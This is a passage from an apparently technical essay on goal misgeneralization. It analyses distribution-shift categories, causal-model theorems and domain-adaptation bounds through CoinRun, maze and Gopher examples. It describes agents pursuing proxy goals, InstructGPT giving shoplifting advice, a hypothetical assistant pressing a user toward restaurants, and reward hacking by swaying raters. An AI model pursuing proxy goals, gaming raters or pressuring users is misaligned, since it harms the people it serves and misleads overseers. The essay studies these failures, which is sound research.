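In training, the cheese is never in the other nine cells, so no amount of training data can determine P(x|y) for those cells. Nor can it determine P(y|x) for images that show the cheese outside the corner. We can say that these probabilities are unchanged only because we know the program and the designer's reward, which is given for reaching the cheese wherever it is. Someone who had only the training mazes and the correct cell for each could not tell whether the rule was "the cell with the cheese" or "the corner".

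Chen and Xia (2026) prove in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that when some deployment inputs lie outside the support of the training distribution, the average of a training conditional probability over the deployment inputs is arbitrary. Measures of concept shift that use such averages then have no definite value. In the maze, one such measure is the share of deployment mazes for which the training rule and the deployment rule pick different cells. This share is 0 if the training rule is "the cell with the cheese" and 0.9 if it is "the corner", and both rules fit every training example. Averaging over the training mazes instead gives a definite value of 0, but it leaves out all the mazes in which the rules differ.

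Chen and Xia propose a measure that avoids this problem. They pair deployment inputs with training inputs, usually similar ones, using optimal transport, which finds the way to rearrange one distribution into another with the least total movement. They then compare the targets within each pair. For the ten-cell maze, the result is 0.9 if any two different cells count as a distance of 1 apart. The pairing makes no difference here, because every training maze has the corner as its target. So a change with no concept shift in the whole image by the standard definition has a lot of it by theirs. Their measure does reflect how badly someone would do by guessing a maze's target from similar training mazes. But it depends only on the mazes and their targets, so it would be just as high for an agent that looks for the cheese and always finds it.

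Even if the support of the training distribution includes every deployment maze, the training sample may contain no mazes with the cheese outside the corner. Tasche notes that an event can be possible in training yet so rare that it appears impossible. If the cheese were outside the corner in one training maze in a million, spread over all nine cells, every deployment maze would be within the support. But a sample of 100,000 mazes, the number Koch and colleagues usually used, would have about a 90 per cent chance of containing no such maze.

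### One shift, three agents

Three agents might all get a perfect score in training mazes, where the cheese is always in the corner, and then be tested in mazes where it is there only 10 per cent of the time. The cheese-seeking agent finds the cheese in every test maze. The corner-seeking agent finds it only when it is in the corner. The third agent can find its way only in images that look familiar, so it also reaches the cheese in the corner but stands still in the other mazes. If the cheese is worth 1 point, their expected returns are 1, 0.1 and 0.1, and their regrets are 0, 0.9 and 0.9.

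The definitions of the three shifts use probabilities that describe the mazes and their targets, so these probabilities are the same for all three agents. The category of shift therefore cannot distinguish the agent that succeeds from the two that fail, or the competent failure from the incompetent one. Wibowo and colleagues build this into their framework by specifying the shift first, separately from the policy, and then asking how well a given policy performs under that shift.

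The three categories don't describe what the agent learned. Shah and colleagues describe training as a choice among functions that score well on the training data, and that choice depends on both inductive biases and chance, such as the network's random starting weights.

The same agent can also fail in different ways under different shifts. Shah and colleagues tested an agent from an earlier DeepMind project that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know at first. It got a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one, and it could see the rewards it had received. During training, a partner that knew the order was sometimes present, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a bad order, the agent followed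 it skilfully past the obstacles and did far worse than a policy that moved at random. Both changes put the agent in situations it had not met in training, but the flipped view produced a capability failure and the bad partner produced goal misgeneralization.

### Harder cases

The misleading partner produces two kinds of shift within a single episode. If the two partners look alike, then before the first penalty the agent sees what it saw in many training episodes where following was right. Following is now wrong, so P(y|x) has changed for inputs that did occur in training. This is concept shift even if the input includes everything the agent observes, and the agent could avoid the first mistake only by luck. Once the agent has been penalized for following its partner, its history contains something that never occurred in training. Exploring is now the best response, and it would have been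 the best response in training too if this had ever happened, so this part is covariate shift outside the training support. Shah and colleagues intend the agent to follow at first and explore after the penalty. The agent's goal therefore fails in the covariate part, where the agent had the information it needed.

Shah and colleagues' language-model example involves no reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues in which a computer asks for the values of unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. Every expression had exactly two unknowns. Gopher generally asked the right number of questions when a new expression had one or three unknowns, but it also asked a question when there were none. For example, it asked what 6 was before adding 6 and 2. It acted as if its goal were to ask at least one question before answering.

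If the input is the dialogue so far and the target is the right reply, this is covariate shift, with the ten samples as the training data. If the input is only the fact that a dialogue has just begun, this is concept shift, because the right reply has changed from a question to an answer. The samples also had no expressions with one or three unknowns, yet Gopher handled the questions properly in those cases. It also made errors of skill, as when it correctly asked for the value of u in 6 + u, was told −4, and gave −4 as the answer. The support problem is milder here than in the maze, because the instructions before the samples cover the case of no unknowns. They mention expressions with "zero or more unknown variables" and tell the computer to give the value once it has the values of all the variables.

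Keys and Chests is covariate shift if the input is the whole level and the target is the best next move, since opening chests is still the only way to earn a reward. It is label shift if each object is a separate example and its kind is the target, since keys and chests look the same as before but keys have gone from a third of the objects to two thirds. For an agent that goes after every key it sees, the relevant target is whether a key has a use. P(y|x) has then changed, because there was a chest for every key in training but there is a chest for only half of them in the test. P(x) has also changed, because keys have become more common, and this combination is the case that Moreno-Torres and colleagues left unnamed.

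In two of Shah and colleagues' examples, the agent's own actions change its inputs. In one game, the agent earns points for collecting apples and loses them when monsters catch it, unless it has a shield, which destroys the monster. The agent was trained in episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always around and shields were worth having. When it was then run for 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. In another game, an agent that never stops learning is rewarded for chopping trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. As it gets better at chopping, it usually cuts down all the trees, and it takes a long time to learn to leave some.

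P(x) changes in both games, which is enough for covariate shift in the usual sense. In Wibowo and colleagues' framework, however, the game with the trees involves no shift, because only the agent's policy has changed. The same is true of the game with the monsters, unless the longer episodes count as a change in the environment.

The maze with two coloured objects is also difficult because it may have no right answer. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) describe the training object as a yellow line and the test objects as a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went to the gem 89 per cent of the time in 102 tests, excluding cases where the red line was in its way. This is covariate shift in the whole image whether the designer wanted lines or yellow objects, but the agent has failed only if the designer wanted lines. If the designer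 never considered which of the two they wanted, P(y|x) has no value for these images, so there is no fact about whether it changed.

Human ratings can leave the same uncertainty. OpenAI tuned its language model InstructGPT to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but the model gave detailed advice to a user who asked how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that training may have contained few harmful questions, so the goal of giving informative answers fitted the training data as well as the intended goal did. However, raters were told to put helpfulness first during training and may have preferred such answers, in which case the model did what its training rewarded. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings of such answers were inconsistent, so it is unclear whether the right answer changed between training and use.

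Concept shift can also occur without goal misgeneralization. Suppose training put the cheese in all ten cells, and the agent learned to fetch it every time. The designer then decides that she wants the agent to stay away from cheese. The mazes are the same, but the right behaviour has changed in every one, even with the whole image as the input. The agent still fetches the cheese and gets a perfect score on the reward it was trained on, so its goal has generalized correctly. This case fits well with one of the older definitions of concept drift that Moreno-Torres and colleagues collected: "A user's behaviors and tasks change with time". In Wibowo and colleagues' terms, the reward mechanism has changed.

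This distinction is harder to make when the intended goal refers to somebody's wishes. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she liked to meet friends in restaurants. During the pandemic she asks for a video call, and the assistant tries to talk her into going to a restaurant. Alice's preferences have changed, but the intended goal of arranging meetings the way she prefers has not. If the input includes her request, this is covariate shift with a misgeneralized goal. If the input is only that she wants to see a friend, it is concept shift.

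### The case for plain covariate shift

One could reply that most of this ambiguity comes from choosing odd inputs. On this view, a category of shift should describe the world, so the input should be everything the agent can observe, whether or not the agent uses it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) sets up the problem this way. In its main model, the policy observes the whole level, the intended goal is a fixed reward function, and only the distribution of levels changes between training and deployment. If the target is the best action, this is covariate shift, and the corner-seeking agent is a bad model that fits the training levels but fails on the new ones.

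An advantage of this view is that it describes the shift the same way for all agents, whereas the walls-only view would need a new description for every feature that some agent ignores. It also distinguishes an agent that ignores the cheese from one that cannot see it. If the agent's camera doesn't show the cheese, the walls are the whole input. The change is then concept shift, and no policy could tell from the image where to go.

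When the agent can see everything relevant, "covariate shift" is therefore the best of the three names for what changes in the mazes. But it conveys very little. Tasche notes that if the input determines the target, P(y|x) stays the same under every possible change of distribution, so every change counts as covariate shift. In a fully visible maze with a fixed reward, that includes moving the cheese, making the walls more complicated and painting the floor blue. The name therefore doesn't distinguish changes that expose a proxy goal from changes that ruin an agent's skills or affect no agent at all.

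Abdel Sadek and colleagues' definition of a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift depends on an intended goal and a proxy goal as well as the distribution of levels. The shift is a rise in the share of levels that distinguish the two goals, from α in training to β at deployment. In the ten-cell maze, the proxy "go to the corner" gives α = 0 and β = 0.9 if no dead end lies on the way to another. In the same mazes, both shares are 0 for the proxy "go to the yellow object" if the cheese is the only yellow object. Even when β is high, the definition only identifies conditions in which goal misgeneralization can arise. An agent that seeks the cheese faces the same shift from α = 0 to β = 0.9 and still finds the cheese every time.

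## What do causal accounts of goal failure add?

The shift categories compare how often situations occur before and after a change. A causal account is meant to identify which part of the process that produces those situations has changed. The Causal Incentives Working Group, whose members use causal graphs to study AI safety, has used this approach to explain why the CoinRun agent ran past its coin. According to the group, the training data could not have taught the agent that the coin's position mattered. That is a good reason not to rely on the agent to pursue the coin, but it attributes the failure to missing knowledge, and an agent can have the wrong goal even when its beliefs about the world are correct.

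### A shift as a change to one mechanism

*Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023), a tutorial by members of the group, starts from the idea that data usually come from several independent mechanisms, and that a distribution shift often changes only a few of them. When a designer moves the cheese, the effect of each action and the reward rule stay the same, so most of what an agent learned in training remains true.

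In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) use a simple class of changes called local interventions, which replace the value v that a variable would have had with f(v), regardless of the values of other variables. Examples include putting the cheese in the middle of every maze or moving it three cells to the left of its usual place. Choosing among local interventions at random can scatter the cheese over ten dead ends. Some shifts, such as biased selection of the data or the appearance of new variables, don't naturally fit this description.

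Knowing the intervention is more informative than knowing the new distribution. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, imagine a fair coin that somebody alters so that one side, say heads, comes up three quarters of the time. The change may have turned half of the tails into heads and left the original heads alone, or it may have turned every tail into a head and half of the original heads into tails. Both changes produce the same frequencies, so nobody could tell them apart by counting. In their framework, a planning agent therefore keeps a probability for each combination of possible intervention and state of the world, and updates these probabilities as it observes more.

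### CoinRun as a causal graph

The tutorial by Carey and colleagues shows CoinRun as a graph in which mechanisms have their own nodes. These mechanisms include the coin-position distribution, which determines where the coin is; the reward function, which determines the reward from the coin's position and the agent's behaviour; and the agent's policy. When Koch and colleagues placed the coin randomly, they changed the coin-position distribution but not the reward function. The agent should have followed the coin to its new position but didn't, and the tutorial marks this missing response with the word "fails!".

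Ward, Everitt and colleagues explain, in a post for the same group, that an arrow from one mechanism to another means that changing the first and retraining the system would change the second. By that test, the CoinRun policy depends on where the coin is placed, since agents trained with some randomly placed coins skipped the coin less often. Without retraining, an agent can respond to a moved coin only through a rule it has already learned, such as "go to wherever the coin is".

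In the ten-cell maze, the category of shift depended on which variables were chosen as input and target. If the causal graph includes the cheese's position as a variable, it gives a single description of the shift, as a change in the mechanism that places the cheese. The graph also represents the policy, which the three categories do not, so it can show that one agent responded to the change and another did not.

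The graph also helps to separate misgeneralization from reward hacking, Ward and colleagues' term for exploiting a misspecified reward. For example, a person may give a good rating to a summary that sounds credible but misses key points. In the graph, the system's behaviour influences the person, who produces the reward, so the system can get more reward by influencing the person. Here the fault lies in how the reward is produced. In misgeneralization, by contrast, the feedback may have been correct but the system extrapolates it wrongly, so in CoinRun the fault lies in the policy's missing response.

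### What the shift categories leave out

Butler and colleagues object that the usual taxonomy is "agnostic to causal structure". It calls every input a covariate, whether the input causes the target, results from it, or only shares a common cause with it. The same covariate shift can therefore come from different causal structures, which determine what a model can still rely on. For example, a symptom is no longer a dependable sign of a disease if the shift changes how the disease produces it, but if only the frequency of the disease has changed, the old model is still usable, with some loss of efficiency.

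Hidden common causes make the problem worse. Suppose a maze generator has two templates. The first makes the floor blue in 80 per cent of mazes and puts the cheese in the corner in 90 per cent, while the second does so in 20 and 10 per cent. Within each template, the floor's colour and the cheese's position are independent. The generator uses the first template for 90 per cent of mazes in training but only 10 per cent at deployment. Let x be the colour of the floor and y whether the cheese is in the corner:

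| Probability | Training | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Blue floor, P(x) | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Cheese in the corner, P(y) | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Cheese in the corner if the floor is blue, P(y\|x) | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| Blue floor if the cheese is in the corner, P(x\|y) | 0.79 | 0.50 |

All four probabilities have changed, so this is the unnamed case that Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered impossible to solve. In causal terms, the only change is how often the generator uses each template. Anyone who could see which template a maze came from could still use the training probabilities for that template. Butler and colleagues call this kind of change a confounder shift. Even if the mechanisms that produce x and y stay the same, a change in the distribution of their hidden common cause can alter P(x), P(y) and P(y|x) together.

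A causal graph can also help people anticipate a failure. Butler and colleagues discuss models that detect skin cancer in photographs on which doctors have marked suspicious areas. Marking habits differ between clinics, so a model that relies on the marks can do well in one clinic and badly in the next, much as the corner-seeking agent does once the cheese has moved. Drawing the graph shows in advance that the marks are an unstable sign of cancer. But the graph describes how the photographs are produced, not what a particular model has learned from them, so somebody still has to test whether the model relies on the marks. Butler and colleagues add that causal graphs of real systems are often wrong or incomplete.

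### What an agent must learn to cope with every shift

Richens and Everitt's theorem connects these graphs to what an agent has learned. They use causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs whose variables are features of the environment, the agent's decision, and a utility that scores the result. Suppose we know which policy the agent would adopt under every local intervention on the environment and every random mixture of such interventions. If all these policies are optimal, they determine the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that influences the utility. If each policy has a regret of at most δ, they determine an approximation that may omit weak causal links and whose errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. So an agent that keeps its regret low under all these interventions must have learned an approximate causal model, at least in the sense that one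 can reconstruct the model from its policies.

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose that a piece of cheese is behind one of two doors and the agent gets 1 point for choosing the right one. We want to know what the agent has learned about p, the probability that the cheese is on the left. We tell it that somebody will leave the cheese where it is with probability q and otherwise put it on the right. The cheese is then on the left with probability qp, so left is the better choice as long as qp is above 0.5. We lower q from 1 until the agent switches to the right-hand door. If an optimal agent switches at q = 0.625, then p = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. An agent with a regret of up to 0.1 might switch anywhere between qp = 0.55 and qp = 0.45, so if it switched at the same q, we would only know that p is between 0.72 and 0.88.

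The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The agent does well under all local interventions on all the environment's variables. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer shifts would still require some causal knowledge, but less of it.
- The agent knows which intervention has occurred. This makes its task easier, so anything it needs to know in this case it also needs when nobody tells it. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) drops the assumption and studies agents that observe only their own history, so that any knowledge of the environment has to be in their memory.
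- The utility function is known, and the interventions do not change it.
- The best policy depends on the distribution of the environment. If one policy is best whatever the distribution, the theorem does not apply.
- The agent's decision does not affect the environmental variables that determine the utility. This excludes most reinforcement learning, including CoinRun, where each move changes where the agent is. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extended the result to tasks in which actions do affect the environment, including tasks with many steps and incomplete observations.

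Even then, the theorem holds only for "almost all" environments. The exceptions are so finely tuned that an environment drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being one. But designers don't draw environments that way, and a generator that puts the coin at the far right with probability exactly 1 is finely tuned.

The theorem also implies that, to adapt to both covariate shift and label shift, a system has to know which way causation runs between the inputs and the target. In the clinic described earlier, 10 per cent of patients were ill, as were 31 per cent of those who coughed. Suppose smoke from a nearby fire now makes every patient cough. Since illness causes coughing, coughing is no longer evidence of illness, and the probability that a coughing patient is ill falls to 10 per cent. If coughing caused the illness, the figure would still be 31 per cent. The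 original data on coughs and illness fit both causal directions equally well, so the system can't work out from them which figure is right.

### The argument from a coin that never moved

Carey and colleagues use the theorem to explain the CoinRun failure in three steps:

1. The coin's position influences the reward, but in training the coin is always at the far right. Because its position never varies, the data show no statistical dependence between the position and the reward. A distribution with a causal link but no matching statistical dependence is called unfaithful.
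2. It is a well-known result in causal discovery, the study of how to infer causal graphs from data, that one cannot learn the graph from such a distribution.
3. By the theorem, an agent that has not learned the graph cannot generalize.

The first step is correct, even though the agent can experiment. The agent can stand in other places and find that they bring no reward, but it has no action that separates the coin from the end of the level.

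The second step is true of what the data can establish, but not of everything a network might learn. The network's inductive biases might favour going to the coin, or it might have learned from other data that coins are usually worth collecting. Richens and Everitt write that an agent cannot learn a causal model, and so cannot generalize, if the training data do not identify the model. This is too strong if "learn" includes arriving at the right model through a helpful bias. But if the data do not identify the model, they do not guarantee that the agent has the right one.

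The third step is the weakest because the theorem concerns agents that cope with every local intervention, while the CoinRun agent had to cope with a change in one variable. An agent that had learned only part of the causal graph might have coped with that change.

The theorem may not apply to the game, even with Ceriscioli and Mohan's extension to tasks in which actions affect the environment. If the agent can see the whole level, "go to the coin" is the best policy wherever the coins tend to be, so the best policy does not depend on the distribution. Richens and Everitt exclude such tasks and prove that they include every task in which the agent observes everything that influences the utility. The theorem fits better if the coin is out of sight and the agent has to search where it is likely to be.

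The theorem also takes as given the causal link that is missing in the tutorial's argument. In that argument, CoinRun's training data don't show the link from the coin's position to the reward. But the theorem's proof starts from a known utility function, and therefore from known direct causes of the utility, and shows how to recover the rest of the graph from the agent's policies.

The weaker conclusion that nothing guarantees generalization does not require a theorem about causal models. Suppose the agent in the ten-cell maze has time to reach only one dead end. One designer wants it to reach the cheese and another wants it to reach the corner, but their training mazes and rewards are identical, so the training method cannot distinguish the two goals. In the 90 per cent of deployment mazes where the cheese is outside the corner, the agent can satisfy at most one designer. Its regrets for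 the two goals therefore add up to at least 0.9, so at least one is 0.45 or more.

Agents can also fail when the data are faithful. When Koch and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels, the data contained evidence of the coin's effect, but the agents still sometimes ran past it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues likewise consider goal misgeneralization a particular risk when the share of distinguishing levels is zero or very close to it. Results about which graphs one can learn usually assume unlimited data and a method that uses all the evidence. A network trained to collect reward loses little reward if it ignores a link that matters in one level out of fifty. It is uncertain in other fields too whether networks learn causal structure when the data permit it. In *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, a review of more than 82 studies, Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and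 colleagues (2026) write that it remains largely unverified how far deep networks for medical images recover causal structure rather than stable correlations.

### A wrong model or a wrong goal

In their slides on the theorem, Richens and Everitt describe a medical assistant that learns to diagnose diseases from symptoms and treatments. People in the training data take painkillers when they feel ill. A new user takes them all the time because of recurring headaches. If the assistant has learned only that people who take painkillers tend to be ill, it may give this user the wrong diagnosis. Its goal is still to find the right disease, but it fails because it has the wrong model of why people take painkillers.

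The corner-seeking agent might have the opposite problem, representing the cheese's position accurately but having no tendency to go there. This is consistent with Richens and Everitt's results. They also prove that an accurate causal model is enough to work out good policies for any utility function that depends on the modelled variables, so the same model of CoinRun would serve an agent that collects coins and one that runs to the end of the level. Although low regret on the intended goal under every shift implies a good causal model, an agent with high regret may have one too.

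We can also apply the theorem with the proxy goal in place of the utility. Where its assumptions hold, even an agent with the wrong goal must have an approximate causal model of everything that influences success at the proxy, if it keeps its regret on the proxy low under every intervention. For an agent that wants to reach the corner, this includes the walls but not the cheese. The theorem leaves open whether the agent also knows where the cheese is.

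Behaviour alone often cannot settle which problem an agent has. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) describe three tasks that each use two of an agent's policy, goal and world model to work out the third. Planning finds the policy, inverse reinforcement learning finds the goal, and their own method finds the world model. In a suspected case of goal misgeneralization, we have the policy, but the goal is in doubt and the agent's world model may be too.

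*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines how much an observer can still infer. In its main example, an AI chooses between treatments A and B and has learned exactly how well each works in the training population. Patients then start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one value. Two causal models fit all the observations equally well, but with the new drug, one gives B a success rate of 80 per cent and A 20 per cent, while the other gives A 80 per cent and B 40 per cent. So even an observer who knows that the AI's goal is for its patients to get well can't predict which treatment it will choose.

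Uncertainty about the goal makes this worse. Bellot and colleagues measure how much more utility the AI expects from treatment B than from treatment A, on a scale from −1 to 1. An observer can be sure that the AI will not choose A only if this difference is above 0 in every model that fits the data. When the goal is known, the difference can be as low as −0.4. If the AI instead has its own measure of health, which indicates a healthy patient at least 90 per cent of the time when the real measure does, the lower bound falls to −0.64. If nothing is known about how the two measures are related, it falls to −1, and the observations no longer rule anything out.

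One could defend the tutorial's explanation by saying that the CoinRun agent wanted reward and wrongly believed that the end of the level produced it. On this view, the wrong goal is an error in the agent's model of the world. An agent with this false belief would run to the right, as would an agent whose goal was to reach the end of the level, so the original experiment can't distinguish them. Missing information is a less natural explanation for the agent that followed a misleading partner, because it kept following even though it could see the resulting penalties. One could still say that it had never learned that partners can be unreliable.

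### Where competence comes in

The mark "fails!" in the tutorial's graph would also apply to an agent that stood still when the coin moved, which would be a capability failure. To distinguish this from goal misgeneralization, a causal account has to include the policy's other responses, such as whether the agent still reaches the corner when the walls change. To describe the corner-seeking agent as competent, the diagram needs a second utility for reaching the corner, alongside the intended one for reaching the cheese.

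It also needs a standard of success. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* calls an agent robustly capable if its policy is optimal for a given utility after every distribution shift. In one example, an agent uses a weather station's reports to answer questions about the weather, then learns that the station's wind gauge has jammed and always shows no wind. If its utility depends on the actual weather, a robustly capable agent stops relying on the gauge and estimates the wind from the other measurements. Few trained agents could meet this standard for every possible shift.

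Richens and colleagues use a more lenient standard of competence. For every goal in a given set, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If the best agent reached the end of a CoinRun level 95 per cent of the time and δ were 0.1, a competent agent would have to reach it at least 85.5 per cent of the time. However, their agents receive the goal as an input. The CoinRun agent does not, so researchers would have to propose "reach the end of the level" as its goal and then measure how often it succeeds.

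They would also have to measure this under changed conditions. Richens and colleagues show that coping with new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. An agent can plan for any goal if it knows how likely each action is to lead to each next state. These probabilities generally don't reveal which of two variables in the same state causes the other, and the agent may need to know that once somebody intervenes on one of them. In CoinRun, researchers could first change how the game generates obstacles and leave the coin in its usual place, then restore the original obstacles and move the coin. An agent that has the proxy goal and the skill to pursue it should reach the end of the level in both tests, but it would get the coin in the second only if the coin was in its way.

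## What do domain adaptation bounds predict for an agent with a proxy goal?

Domain adaptation theorems bound how much worse a predictor can do at deployment than in training. The best-known of these theorems correctly implies that an agent with a proxy goal may fail, but it implies exactly the same about an agent that has learned the intended goal.

The theorems concern single predictions, so we must simplify CoinRun to apply them. Suppose the agent makes one choice per level, whether to detour for the coin or keep right. No training level needs a detour, because the coin always lies on the way. At deployment, 80 per cent of levels need one, and the other 20 per cent come from the same distribution as the training levels. The coin-seeking agent detours whenever the coin is out of the way, while the right-going agent always keeps right. Both can see the whole level and choose correctly in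 every training level. At deployment, the coin-seeking agent is still always correct, but the right-going agent is wrong 80 per cent of the time.

### Two bounds on the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, deal with predictions that are either 0 or 1, which here can stand for keeping right and detouring. They call a rule that makes such predictions a hypothesis, h, and the set of rules under consideration a hypothesis class, H. Training conditions are the "source" and deployment conditions the "target", so ε_S(h) is the probability that h is wrong in training and ε_T(h) the probability that it is wrong at deployment. Two labelling functions, f_S and f_T, give the correct answers. Theorem 1 holds for every hypothesis:

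ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d₁ + min{E_S|f_S − f_T|, E_T|f_S − f_T|}

- ε_S(h) is the source error, which training tries to reduce.
- d₁ is the divergence between the input distributions. It is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of inputs, so it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions with no inputs in common.
- The last term is the difference between the labelling functions. It measures how far the correct answers differ, averaged over the training inputs or the deployment inputs, whichever gives the smaller number.

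In the example, the source error is 0 for both agents. The labelling difference is also 0, because the coin's position determines the correct choice in the same way in training and at deployment. The set of levels that need a detour has a probability of 0 in training and 0.8 at deployment. No other set differs by more, and d₁ is twice the largest difference, so d₁ is 1.6. The bound is therefore 1.6, which rules out nothing because no error probability can exceed 1. It is twice as large as it needs to be, because the last step of the proof uses all of d₁. An error probability cannot change by more than the largest difference in the probability of any set, which is half of d₁.

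Ben-David and colleagues had other reasons to look for a better measure. Nobody can estimate d₁ accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and it counts differences that affect no hypothesis in the class. A new sky colour increases d₁ even if every hypothesis in H ignores the sky. They therefore consider only the inputs on which two hypotheses disagree. The HΔH-divergence is twice the largest change in disagreement for any pair h, h′ in H:

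d_HΔH = 2 max |P_S(h ≠ h′) − P_T(h ≠ h′)|

They also replace the labelling difference with λ, the combined error of the best single hypothesis. If h* is the hypothesis with the lowest sum of source and target error, then λ = ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*). When λ is large, no hypothesis in the class does well in both conditions. The resulting bound is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH + λ

The proof is short. Write ε_T(h, h*) for the probability that h and h* disagree at deployment, and ε_S(h, h*) for the same probability in training. Then

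ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_T(h, h*)
 
≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_S(h, h*) + ½ d_HΔH
 
≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*) + ½ d_HΔH
 
= ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH + λ

The first line holds because whenever h is wrong, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. The second holds because the disagreement between h and h* cannot grow by more than the largest change in disagreement for any pair of hypotheses. The third holds because whenever h and h* disagree in training, one of them is wrong.

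Theorem 2 is the version for finite samples. It uses the divergence measured on m unlabelled inputs from each distribution and adds an allowance for sampling error:

4 √[(2d log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m]

The bound holds with confidence 1 − δ, and d is the VC dimension of H, the size of the largest set of inputs that H can label in every possible way.

### The same number for both agents

Let H contain only the coin-seeking and the right-going hypotheses. They agree in every training level and disagree in 80 per cent of the deployment levels, so half the divergence is 0.8. The coin-seeking hypothesis makes no errors in training or deployment, so λ is 0.

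| Hypothesis | Source error | Actual target error | Theorem 1 | Bound with HΔH-divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-seeking | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Right-going | 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The bound is exact for the right-going agent but uninformative for the coin-seeking agent, which makes no errors even though the bound allows for them in every level where an agent could go wrong.

The right-going agent's disagreement with h*, the coin-seeking hypothesis, grows from 0 to 0.8, while the coin-seeking agent's stays at 0. The second line of the proof removes this difference by replacing each agent's change with the largest change for any pair of hypotheses. This substitution makes the bound hold for every hypothesis in the class at once, so a designer can rely on it whichever agent training produces, but cannot use it to predict which agent that will be.

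The allowance for sampling error is small because the class has a VC dimension of only 1. With 100,000 unlabelled levels from each distribution and 95 per cent confidence, it is about 0.07, which raises the bound to 0.87.

Estimating the divergence doesn't require knowing the designer's goal. Ben-David and colleagues train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs and calculate the divergence from its errors. In the example, the best such classifier would label a level as deployment if reaching the coin requires a detour. It would misclassify only the 20 per cent of deployment levels that require no detour, which gives a divergence of 2 × (1 − 0.2) = 1.6.

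Estimating λ, however, requires correct answers from deployment, and Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough of those would not need to adapt a source classifier. When they tested their theory on classifying Amazon product reviews as positive or negative, they treated λ as negligible, because one classifier that gives weight to positive and negative words probably works for all products. It is just as reasonable to assume that some setting of a CoinRun network's weights would make the agent go to the coin wherever it is. But a small λ means only that the class contains a good hypothesis, and training may still produce a different one.

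In the review experiments, more distant source domains led to higher errors, so the divergence helped to rank the domains. But for classifiers trained on book or DVD reviews and used on clothing reviews, the estimated distance alone was well above 0.5, so the bound could not forecast the error.

Even as a ranking, the bound can fail to reflect changes that matter for a proxy goal. If 2 per cent of training levels need a detour, half the divergence falls from 0.8 to 0.78, which becomes the bound for the coin-seeking agent. The bound for the right-going agent stays at 0.8 because its source error rises to 0.02. These changes are small, but when Koch and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels, their agents skipped it about a third as often.

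### A larger class makes the bound worse

A neural network can represent far more than two rules. Suppose that every deployment level also has scenery that never occurred in training. The two agents ignore scenery, so half the divergence is still 0.8 as long as H contains only their hypotheses. Suppose H also includes a third hypothesis that makes the same choices as the coin-seeking one in familiar scenery and the opposite choices in new scenery. These two hypotheses agree in every training level and disagree in every deployment level, so half the divergence is now 1. Since λ is still 0, the bound is 1 for all three hypotheses. It has risen only because H now includes a worse rule that fits the training data.

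The new scenery is necessary for this result. In the original example, a fifth of the deployment levels come from the training distribution, and any hypothesis with no training errors is also correct on those levels. Half the divergence cannot exceed half of d₁, so the bound stays at 0.8 however many hypotheses the class contains.

Even this limit disappears with finite samples. With 100,000 levels from each distribution, the allowance for sampling error alone reaches 1 when the VC dimension is about 256, far below that of the networks that play such games. The measured divergence can also be useless. If a network can fit any labeling of the sampled levels, and no level occurs in both samples, two of its hypotheses agree on every level in one sample and disagree on every level in the other. This makes half the measured divergence 1, even if the same program generated both samples with the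 same settings.

### When no learner can have a guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) examines learners that receive labelled examples from training and unlabelled inputs from deployment, as an agent would if it could see the deployment levels in advance. The paper analyses which of three assumptions would guarantee success: a small divergence, a small λ, or covariate shift, under which the correct answer to any given input stays the same.

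By the earlier bound, a rule with low training error also has low deployment error if the divergence and λ are both small. Covariate shift cannot replace either condition. One of their examples places the training inputs at odd multiples of a small number and the deployment inputs at even multiples, all between 0 and 1. Every training input has the label 0 and every deployment input has the label 1. Covariate shift holds because no input occurs in both conditions. The class consists of rules that output 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. The divergence for this class is tiny because any interval contains nearly the same share of the odd and even points. But a threshold that is right in training is wrong at nearly every deployment point, so λ is close to 1.

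The coin example has the other combination, covariate shift and a small λ with a large divergence. For this combination, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues construct input distributions where, for any learner and any sample size, some labelling of the deployment inputs gives an error of at least one half with probability at least one half. They use two labelling rules that agree on all training inputs and give opposite answers on the deployment inputs that matter. The learner receives the same data under both rules, so if it does well under one, it does badly under the other.

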